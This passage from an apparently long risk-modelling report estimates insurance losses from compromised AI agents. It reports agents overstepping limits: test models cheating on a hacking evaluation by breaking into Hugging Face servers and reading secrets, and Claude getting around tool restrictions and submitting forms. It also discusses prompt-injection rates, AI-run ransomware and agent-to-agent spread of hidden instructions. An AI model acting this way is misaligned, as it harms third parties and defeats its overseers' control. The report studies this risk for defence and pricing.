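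An average is the wrong figure for a maximum. Verizon also published a range for individual breaches, with an upper end of about $10 million for 100,000 records and $27.5 million for a million. For 400,000 records the upper end would be about $19 million, so $20 million is a reasonable estimate of a severe loss for the distributor. The $50 rate works here only because of the size of the breach, and it would probably be badly wrong for a much larger or smaller database. For 4 million records it would give $200 million, while the upper end of Verizon's range is about $50 million. For 4,000 records it would give $200,000, while the upper end is about $2.6 million.

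The loss also depends on what the records contain. Losing a file of names and email addresses costs little compared with losing the same number of medical histories or bank details, and losing a single document, such as a plan to acquire another company, could cost more than losing the whole customer file.

### Agents that go beyond their permissions

So far the method has assumed that a steered agent stays within its permissions. A capable model may gain access that nobody granted it.

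The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a much harder test, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

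AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The distributor's agent would run with its safeguards on, so the result has little bearing on the $31 million estimate, which assumes the main protections work. It matters more for the $80 million estimate of the worst credible case, because that estimate assumes protections fail.

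A practical response is to draw an inner boundary around what the agent has permission to do and an outer one around every system its machine can connect to, whether or not the agent has a login there. If the distributor's warehouse software is on the same network, the outer estimate should allow for the whole business stopping, not just payments. Separate networks, offline backups and the bank's own controls are better candidates for the outer limit than any permission setting. Even if these fail, shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, though customers and suppliers could lose more.

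A new model can also change the maximum loss even if the agent's permissions stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the AISI network that its successors beat every time. A company's estimate could therefore become outdated if its provider upgrades the model automatically. Trout and colleagues see a similar trend in real incidents, and think the worst plausible harm is growing because agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability.

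The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can reach systems far beyond those they are permitted to use. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than in its public products, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and some searched other companies' systems for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, two days after they entered its production systems.

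No outsider steered these agents, so this was not a compromise in the sense used here (Laux and colleagues put it in their event family for bad automated decisions). The agents found the way in themselves, so the breach was almost entirely their doing. The damage was modest. Rooprai and Saini write that neither this incident nor similar ones at Anthropic and Meta caused any reported damage, and OpenAI says that its customer data and products were unaffected. But OpenAI had to delay training runs, lock away the weights of the main model involved and pay for a long investigation. Such recovery and interruption costs can be large even when nobody steals any money. An estimate based only on the agents' permissions would have put Hugging Face's loss at zero.

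Less serious cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, with a made-up memory of seeing someone who matched the description.

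Again the agent was responsible, with no outsider involved. The police tip cost little, but it shows how easily a company could misclassify an agent's access in an inventory. The company might list web browsing under "read", although an agent that can open a web page can often submit a form on it too. If the same agent worked for a bank or a hospital, a false statement in its employer's name could lead to a lawsuit.

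### What attackers have done with AI agents

In the JadePuffer attack, the agent belonged to the attacker. Sysdig, a security company, considers it the first documented case of ransomware in which an AI model ran the whole extortion. The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved on to a production database. CybelAngel's *JADEPUFFER* reports that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items there and destroyed the originals, leaving the victim no way to recover them. After one failed login, the agent corrected its approach in 31 seconds.

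Neither the victim's name nor a figure for its loss has been published. ITPro reports that none of the techniques was new, and that the AI's contribution was to combine them into a complete attack. A skilled criminal could have done the same damage by hand, so the case is weak evidence that agents increase the worst loss, but better evidence that they make such attacks cheaper and faster. It gives deployers a reason to estimate the loss from "change" permissions as if nobody will have time to intervene, and to count a backup as a limit on the loss only if the agent's credentials can't delete it.

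The Binance theft is by far the largest of these losses, and AI's role in it is disputed. Binance says the attackers worked for five months and compromised two engineers' computers, one of them through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used one of those computers and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began the theft with stolen credentials. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

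Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by claiming that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. Later, the article says, as Reuters does, that the tool helped them reach the developers' systems, which is an earlier step. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says that "none of it required a model".

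It is unclear whether the attackers could have reached the developers without the tool, so nobody can say how much of the $6.3 billion was due to AI. An estimate of the maximum loss for that tool doesn't require this figure. If attackers could get from the tool to a developer's computer and from there to the wallets, the estimate should include the money in the wallets, even if the tool is only one step in the attack. The cause matters more when using the theft as evidence of how often agents cause losses.

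The size of the loss also depends on when it is measured and for whom. Binance reported on November 3 that about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen. Nine days later, AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) put the frozen amount at more than $2.7 billion, of which the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. A judge would normally then decide who gets the money. If all the frozen assets were returned, the net loss would be about $3.5 billion. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance had by then replaced everything stolen, which moved the loss from customers to the exchange without reducing it. An estimate made before an attack should start from the gross loss and subtract recoveries only where there is good reason to expect them.

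### Leaked model weights

The method works least well for model weights because, like a stolen customer file, they can't be recalled once copies exist. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and copies spread online within days.

If an attacker obtains the model's weights, an inventory of permissions does not limit the harm, because the attacker can connect the model to any tools and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot see what the attacker does with the model or switch it off. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened its controls on access to weights.

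Part of the loss can still be estimated. The developer keeps its own copy of the model but loses the advantage of being the only one with it. If that advantage earns it $20 million a month in profit, and rivals would catch up in six months anyway, the leak costs it at most about $120 million. The harm to everyone else depends on what the model can do and how soon people could get something similar elsewhere. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July test agents soon. If they do, a leak of those agents' weights would matter less each month.

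For the most capable models, there is not yet a sound basis for estimating a maximum loss. A developer should report a leak of model weights as a separate scenario with no known maximum, because including a figure for it in the total would make the total look more reliable than it is.

Leaked weights can also harm a deployer that has trained a model on its own files, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. If the distributor had trained its agent's model on customer records and run it on its own machines, leaked weights could expose some of those records, and the $20 million would apply even if nobody had accessed the database.

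## Estimating frequency and severity without a claims record

The distributor has totals of $31 million and $80 million for a compromise of its agent, but no estimate of how often one will happen. A company that expects such a loss once in 20 years should prepare very differently from one that expects it once in 20,000. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) reports that the cost of cyber losses has been widely studied, but that estimates of their likelihood are still largely qualitative.

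Cyber insurers also started without a claims record, as Zhu points out. Estimates for AI agents can draw on recorded incidents, security tests, expert judgement and comparable failures in other software. These sources are biased in different ways, so it helps to use more than one.

### Recorded incidents

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of deployments that could have had one. For AI, public data on both numbers are missing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that no public source has complete figures on how many large financial firms suffer data breaches each year after attacks that use AI. Verizon's 2026 breach report, one of the largest collections, drew on more than 31,000 incidents of all kinds but identified only 50 breaches at large financial organisations.

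Commercial databases contain more events but often omit the size of the loss. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 cyber events that the data company Advisen had collected for 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3%, included both a dollar loss and basic facts about the company. Firms also avoid publicity, and reports arrive late, so such databases undercount events in the most recent years.

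Trout and colleagues tried to make up for the missing counts by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of AI use. Their incident index averages four series: media reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reported content. Their usage index averages figures for users, messages, computing volume and business spending, with spending given double weight. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

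Leaving out any one series still gives a fall of between 69% and 89%, and 44 of the 45 combinations tested show a fall. But the size of the fall depends heavily on which series are compared. Media-reported incidents fell by 91% relative to business spending over the two years, while OpenAI's content-moderation actions fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages over the one year with data.

The index can't supply a rate for the distributor. Trout and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses, and copyright suits and account bans have little to do with hijacked agents. But it does show why the unit matters. Even if the rate per message falls by 80%, the rate per deployment doubles when each deployment handles ten times as many messages.

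A record with no compromises can still set an upper limit on their rate. If an insurer has covered 2,000 deployments for a year without a compromise, the true rate is probably below 3 in 2,000, or 0.15% a year. At a higher rate, the insurer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. This assumes that the deployments are independent and that the insurer would have heard about a compromise. This method doesn't help with rare disasters, because three years without a worldwide attack on agents is compatible with any rate up to about one a year.

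### From a test result to a yearly rate

Many companies hire red teams, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, and a red team's success rate is an obvious substitute for claims. Suppose that the distributor's agent receives 10,000 hostile inputs a year, such as emails with hidden instructions. In tests, 0.1% of these inputs make the agent obey. The distributor thinks that 1% of those successes would get past its other checks and reach a harmful action, such as a large false payment. The yearly rate is then

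10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

or one harmful action every ten years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product for cyberattacks: the volume of attacks, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would have caused without AI. That step makes sense for judging an AI model, but an insurer should leave it out because it pays for the whole loss.

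The distributor can count hostile inputs in its mail logs, though it will miss those that nobody recognised. The two percentages are much less certain. If the red team succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.6%, and the 1% is often a guess. An error of ten times in each has this effect:

| Error in the two percentages | Harmful actions a year | Roughly |
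|---|---|---|
| Both ten times too high | 0.001 | one in 1,000 years |
| One ten times too high | 0.01 | one in 100 years |
| Neither | 0.1 | one in 10 years |
| One ten times too low | 1 | one a year |
| Both ten times too low | 10 | nearly one a month |

The extremes differ by a factor of 10,000, but if the two errors are independent, they will seldom both be extreme in the same direction. If each tenfold range is treated as a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about 0.004 to 2.6. The mean of that distribution is 0.7 a year, seven times the central estimate, because the high values raise the mean far more than the low ones reduce it. An insurer that set its premium from 0.1 would probably charge too little.

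Red teams can overestimate or underestimate how easy attacks are. They may switch off safeguards or work without a security team watching, which makes attacks look too easy. But they also have limited time, and the developer may already have trained the model to resist the standard attacks, which can make attacks look too hard.

Attackers who adapt cause a deeper problem, because the formula treats the 10,000 inputs as separate tries with the same odds. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that every hostile text works one time in 1,000, or that one text in 1,000 works every time. An attacker who rents the same model can search for that text in private and then send only that text. If all 10,000 inputs worked, the distributor would face 100 harmful actions a year, until somebody blocked the text. NIST's testers reached a much higher success rate with new attacks, so this worry is more than theoretical.

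Adaptation also makes successes come in bursts. The usual Poisson model assumes that the variance of the yearly count equals its average. Gomes finds that assumption rarely defensible for AI subscriptions, where heavy use comes in bursts, and suggests the negative binomial distribution, which allows a larger variance. That distribution suits attacks for the same reason. If the average of 0.1 payments a year came from one campaign of ten payments each century, the chance of any loss in a given year would fall from 9.5% to 1%, but the loss would be ten times as large.

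Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores in pricing as "quasi-actuarial data". Zhu is more cautious, arguing that developers' evaluations show how losses could happen but are not loss experience. Tests are probably most reliable for comparisons. If a new filter cuts the success rate of attacks from 0.1% to 0.02%, the yearly rate of successful attacks falls by four-fifths however many hostile inputs the agent receives, as long as attackers don't learn to beat the filter.

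### Expert judgement

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, presents one of the few complete quantitative models in this field. The model covers criminals and states that use AI to attack others. It does not cover hijacked agents, but a model of them would need much the same parts.

The model describes each of nine kinds of attack with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through every step in a series taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

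One scenario is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 gangs and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They narrowed these down to ten-person gangs that target firms of this size, both steal and encrypt the data, and break in through a software flaw. About 10 gangs remained, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The gangs' working hours suggested 150 attempts a year each and past successes suggested 350, so the team settled on 200. Without help from AI, the expected damage worldwide is

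10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

where 0.064 is the chance of success. As a check, the team scaled up the gangs' implied ransom income to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, had counted $813 million for 2024. That is reassuringly close, though a total can be right when several of its factors are wrong.

To add AI, the team asked nine security experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given task from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. This scenario alone took 50 estimates per expert, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. Finally, a computer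 drew values from the estimated ranges at random, 100,000 times. Using the simulated experts, the ransomware scenario gave these yearly losses:

| Attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for the 2025 models is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, because the $102 million is the product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result in a skewed distribution with a much higher average.

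Estimated average losses rose with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had, which removed the largest losses and lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore hard to believe. In the one scenario where the team used both human and simulated experts, the humans expected much larger increases, with differences of more than a factor of ten.

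Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their model is also a poor source for a maximum loss, because they asked about averages and did not model extreme losses separately. The $2.9 billion is a high estimate of the average annual loss, and a bad year could cost far more. To get a rate for one company, an estimator would have to divide the 128 successful attacks a year in the no-AI case by the number of possible targets. If there are a million, each has about a 0.013% chance of being successfully attacked in a year.

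Some critics would ask experts to estimate the outcome directly rather than estimate each part of a model. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant guesses that this would work better than the model, and a member of the modelling team concedes that the model's main limitation is probably its reliance on two benchmarks. Asking directly avoids multiplying errors, but it hides why experts disagree. Asking both ways takes little extra work, and a large gap between the answers can show the estimator what to re-examine.

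*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, combines the two approaches for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. It pairs a model of attackers' capability, willingness and damage with a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. The survey asked what would happen if AI made the most powerful kind of exploit widely available. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, but asking for the chance of exceeding a fixed amount gives a point on the exceedance curve, unlike asking for an average.

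The way an estimator combines experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. If three experts put a yearly rate at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the median is 0.01 but the average is 0.037, and nearly all of that average comes from the highest estimate. The average is right for pricing if all three experts are equally credible, but the median is safer if one of them may have misread the question. For example, one of SaferAI's experts gave a value three times lower than the no-AI figure, which the expert seems to have overlooked.

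### Outages and supply-chain attacks

Large failures of ordinary software have a claims record, which failures of AI agents lack. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and find events that hit at least two organisations. They found more than 150 such events, which led to over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors.

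Four of these events cost around $1 billion or more: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike. Four in five years is 0.8 a year, the same rate as in an earlier list of 24 such events over 30 years. CrowdStrike was a faulty update rather than an attack, so the rate for attacks alone is three in five years, or 0.6 a year. If an estimator guesses that one in 20 future attacks of this kind will spread through a component of AI agents, the rate is 0.03 a year, or once in 33 years. With only three events, the 0.6 could reasonably be anything from 0.2 to 1.5. No data supports the one-in-20 share, which should rise as agents become more common.

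Outages at cloud and model providers are easier to count, because providers publish when each one began and ended. These records are good evidence of how often a shared service fails and for how long, but not of what happens in a compromise. A provider can restart a failed service within hours, while a company that has lost control of its agent may have to check every payment before restarting it. Recovery times after ransomware are a better guide to the distributor's interruption of 5 to 20 days.

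### Updating the rate as data age

An estimator can combine a starting estimate with later experience by treating the estimate as if it were a small amount of data. Suppose the distributor's insurer starts from the tested rate of 0.1 a year and gives it the weight of half an incident in five deployment-years. It then watches 20 similar agents for a year. The new rate is

(0.5 + incidents) / (5 + deployment-years)

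With no incidents the estimate is 0.5/25, or 0.02 a year, and with one it is 0.06. The five in the formula determines how much experience it takes to change the estimate. That number should be small when the starting figure is as uncertain as this one. Twenty agents on the same model provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

The formula treats a deployment-year from 2024 as equal to one from 2026, which is hard to defend because AI capabilities are growing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in one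 year and a hundredfold in two.

Estimates of how fast AI's cyber capabilities are growing have also dated quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that trend.

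Task length is a measure of ability, and defenders have access to the same models as attackers, so nobody should multiply last year's attack rate by ten. But last year's incidents involved much weaker agents and attackers. A simple remedy is to give each record the weight

w = 2^(−a/h)

where a is its age and h is a chosen half-life. The estimator applies the weights to both the incidents and the deployment-years. With invented data:

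| Year | Deployment-years | Compromises | Rate | Weight, 12-month half-life | Weight, 3.6-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2026 | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 1 | 1 |

The unweighted rate is 1.1%. Weighting with a 12-month half-life raises it to 1.3%, and a 3.6-month half-life raises it to 1.5%. Weighting cannot raise the estimate above the highest rate on record, so if the rate is still climbing, all three figures are too low for 2027 and the estimator has to project the trend separately. A short half-life also discounts most of the evidence. With one incident a month and a half-life of 3.6 months, the weights add up to about six incidents, however long the record.

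Late reporting makes this worse because the newest data, which get the most weight, are the least complete. If insurers normally hear of only 60% of a year's compromises by the end of that year, the true count for 2026 is about 100 and the rate is 2.5%. In this example, that correction matters more than the choice of half-life.

Cost data need a longer half-life than attack-rate data. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average cost of recovering from ransomware was about $1.8 million in 2023, $2.7 million in 2024 and $1.5 million in 2025. An estimate based only on the latest year would mostly reflect noise. When the provider replaces the model, the company should repeat the red-team tests instead of giving the old results a lower weight.

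### Heavy tails

Most cyber losses are small, and a few are enormous. In the data that Malavasi and colleagues used, the 719 malicious data breaches had a median loss of $0.5 million and an average of $25 million. Insurers often fit one distribution to everyday claims and another to the largest ones, as *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains. For the largest, the usual choice is a Pareto law, under which the share of incidents that cost more than x is

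(m/x)^α

Here m is the minimum loss and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. At an index of 1.5, losses above $100 million are about 32 times rarer than losses above $10 million. At 1 they are 10 times rarer, and at 0.7 only 5 times. With a minimum loss of $1 million:

| Tail index | Loss exceeded by one incident in 200 | Average loss, no cap | Average, capped at $1 billion | Average, capped at $10 billion |
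|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $34 million | $3 million | $2.9 million | $3.0 million |
| 1 | $200 million | infinite | $7.9 million | $10 million |
| 0.7 | $1.9 billion | infinite | $24 million | $50 million |

The second column applies no cap. The average is infinite at an index of 1 or below because larger losses do not become rare fast enough to offset their size. At 0.7, losses ten times larger are only five times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much to the average as the one before. In practice, the average of past claims never stabilizes and jumps whenever a new record loss arrives.

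The figures in the table are per incident, not per year. At 0.1 incidents a year, the 1-in-200-year loss is the loss that 1 incident in 20 exceeds, which is $7 million at a tail index of 1.5, $20 million at 1 and $72 million at 0.7. The heavier the tail, the more an error in the rate changes this figure. A rate ten times higher multiplies the 1-in-200-year loss by 4.6 at an index of 1.5, but by 27 at 0.7.

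### What studies of cyber losses find

Several studies put the tail index for cyber losses below 1. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies by Martin Eling and co-authors with values between 0.6 and 0.7. It gives 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, and 1 to 2 as the standard assumption for most major property damage in Swiss solvency tests. Malavasi and colleagues found even heavier tails for cyber losses, with typical estimates below 0.5, and concluded that the mean is infinite in nearly every type of attack and industry.

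Henderson and colleagues found that events become 5 to 7 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to a power-law index of about 0.7 to 0.85. They measured size by the number of insured victims, as a proxy for cost, and acknowledge that two events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost. Extrapolating from this pattern, they expect an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once in 206 years. Such an event would be 100 times the size of the largest in their data, so the estimate depends on the power law holding far beyond the sizes they observed.

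*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reaches a different result. Its estimate from a set of cybercrime complaints corresponds to an index of about 1.24, which gives a finite average loss. About 87% of those complaints concerned fraud, whereas Advisen collects major losses from news, regulators and other public sources. Both results may be right for their own data, because an individual fraud victim can lose only a limited amount, and a large company's loss is more likely to become public.

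The estimation method adds to the disagreement. Malavasi and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the largest losses by the largest loss below that group, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and inverts the average to give the tail index. If the largest losses are $800 million, $200 million and $100 million, and the next is $50 million, the ratios are 16, 4 and 2, and the index is 0.62. Without the $800 million loss, it would be 0.96. Real samples are larger, but a few events still strongly influence the estimate.

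For a single deployment, these figures probably all exaggerate the tail. The databases mix small firms with giant ones, so some of the variation in losses comes from differences in company size. An index of 0.7 is more suitable for an insurer's whole portfolio than for the distributor, whose size is known.

### Putting a limit on the tail

No company can lose an infinite amount, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure a real data set comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. Modellers can avoid an infinite mean by cutting the distribution off or by making it fall faster far out in the tail. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) compares such options for the number of records that hackers steal. A Pareto distribution with an upper limit and a lognormal distribution, which has no limit, fit the data equally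 well and are statistically indistinguishable, so evidence for a limit has to come from outside the data.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected Shortfall Estimation for Apparently Infinite-Mean Models of Operational Risk*, take it from the value of the company. They then stretch each loss y with the formula

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest loss and H the upper limit. With L at $1 million and H at $1 billion, a $10 million loss hardly changes, a $900 million loss becomes $2.3 billion, and a loss at the limit becomes infinite. The stretched losses have no upper limit, so the estimator can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed law to them and convert the result back. The average is then finite. For a stretched tail with an index of 0.7, it comes to about $21 million with a $1 billion limit and $45 million with a $10 billion limit, close to the figures for a simple cap. The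 advantage over a cap is that the tail bends gradually instead of stopping dead. The limit remains a major input either way, because raising it tenfold roughly doubles the average.

For one deployment, the limit on losses can come from tracing what the agent can reach. Suppose that the distributor can't lose more than $80 million, that every harmful action costs at least $1 million, and that one happens every ten years on average. The tail index then doesn't affect the maximum, but it largely determines how often a loss reaches it. An $80 million loss would occur about once in 7,000 years at an index of 1.5, once in 800 years at 1, and once in 215 years at 0.7. At 0.7, the loss is slightly rarer than the 1-in-200-year standard. Doubling the rate of harmful actions to 0.2 a year would bring it within the standard, but no test, database or panel of experts can yet distinguish between those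 two rates.

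## Adding up losses when many deployments share one model

The distributor's $80 million is one company's loss. An insurer with 1,000 such customers needs to know how many of them could suffer a loss in the same year. Adding up 1,000 worst cases gives far too high a total unless a single cause could affect all of them, so the estimator has to look for what the deployments have in common.

### How one flaw becomes many losses

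When a shared component fails, every deployment that uses it can become vulnerable on the same day. This could happen if a provider releases a model update with a weakness in it, or if the maker of a popular connector loses its customers' keys. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. They add that security researchers, not criminals, found most of the known flaws of this kind. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also counts prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search as shared components, because a change to any of them reaches every agent that relies on it.

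Other weaknesses affect more than one supplier. The same hidden-text attack, for example, might work on models from several companies. Trout and colleagues also mention poisoned data that gets into several developers' training sets, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that most agents use to connect to tools. An insurer that limits its exposure to each provider would still be exposed to these weaknesses, because its customers who use Anthropic's models and those who use OpenAI's would suffer losses together.

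Harm can also spread from agent to agent, even if they run on unrelated models. A compromised agent at one company can pass its hidden instructions to an agent at another in a message. A harmless early version of this occurred in 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out again.

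For a shared component, the insurer needs a list of the customers that use it. For a common weakness, it has to start from every customer with an agent. For an attack that spreads between agents, it needs to know which customers' agents communicate with each other. One attack can involve all three, so the insurer shouldn't simply add the three estimates.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that correlated losses from a shared model differ from those insurers know from hurricanes. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its wind speed gives a rough measure of the damage to expect, whereas a faulty model has no such measure. Losses from a faulty model also have no geographical limit, according to a reinsurance broker's white paper described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

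Leung and colleagues call the largest possible loss unbounded because the number of users keeps growing. That is too strong for an insurer, whose losses cannot exceed the sum of its policy limits, even if that sum is far more than it could pay.

### How many firms depend on the same provider

Trout and colleagues put three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, above 80% of deployments. They take the figure from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and it seems to rest on shares of spending. The newer edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), came out on November 3 and gives these shares of what businesses spend on models through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model:

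| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 88% | 95% |

The chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same provider rose from about 28% to about 41%, which matters more for accumulation than the total's rise from 88% to 95%. Surveys differ on how the providers rank, though. An earlier one by another investment firm, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%.

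Spending is also a poor substitute for a count of deployments. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at 4% of spending but 19% of usage, because they are cheap. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from the finance company Ramp and reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two largest providers' revenue from businesses. Shares of spending therefore mostly describe a few technology and finance companies. An insurer of wholesalers and dentists would do better to count each provider's customers.

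In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for some kind of AI. Of the businesses that pay for AI, 79% pay Anthropic and 71% pay OpenAI, so at least half must pay both. That overlap could be good or bad for an insurer. A business that keeps OpenAI's model as a backup for Anthropic's is better protected against an outage, but one that runs an agent on each is exposed to flaws in both. Payment data doesn't show which of these a business is doing, or whether it runs an agent at all.

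### Models that make the same mistakes

Several studies suggest that models from different companies don't fail independently, so an insurer may not be able to rely on spreading its customers among providers to limit its exposure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they shared neither company nor design. This is bad for insurers because companies tend to give their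 most important work to the most accurate models.

More recent studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

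Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves, because some have a plausible wrong answer that many models choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer to that question. Kim and colleagues' baseline of one in three doesn't include this correction, so it probably overstates how alike any two models are. The difference may matter little to an insurer, because if every model misreads the same kind of invoice, the claims arrive together whether the fault lies in the models or in the invoice.

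Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the 20 rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Part of that gap is justified because some applicants suited none of the jobs, but it also shows that 20 separate decisions can be far from independent.

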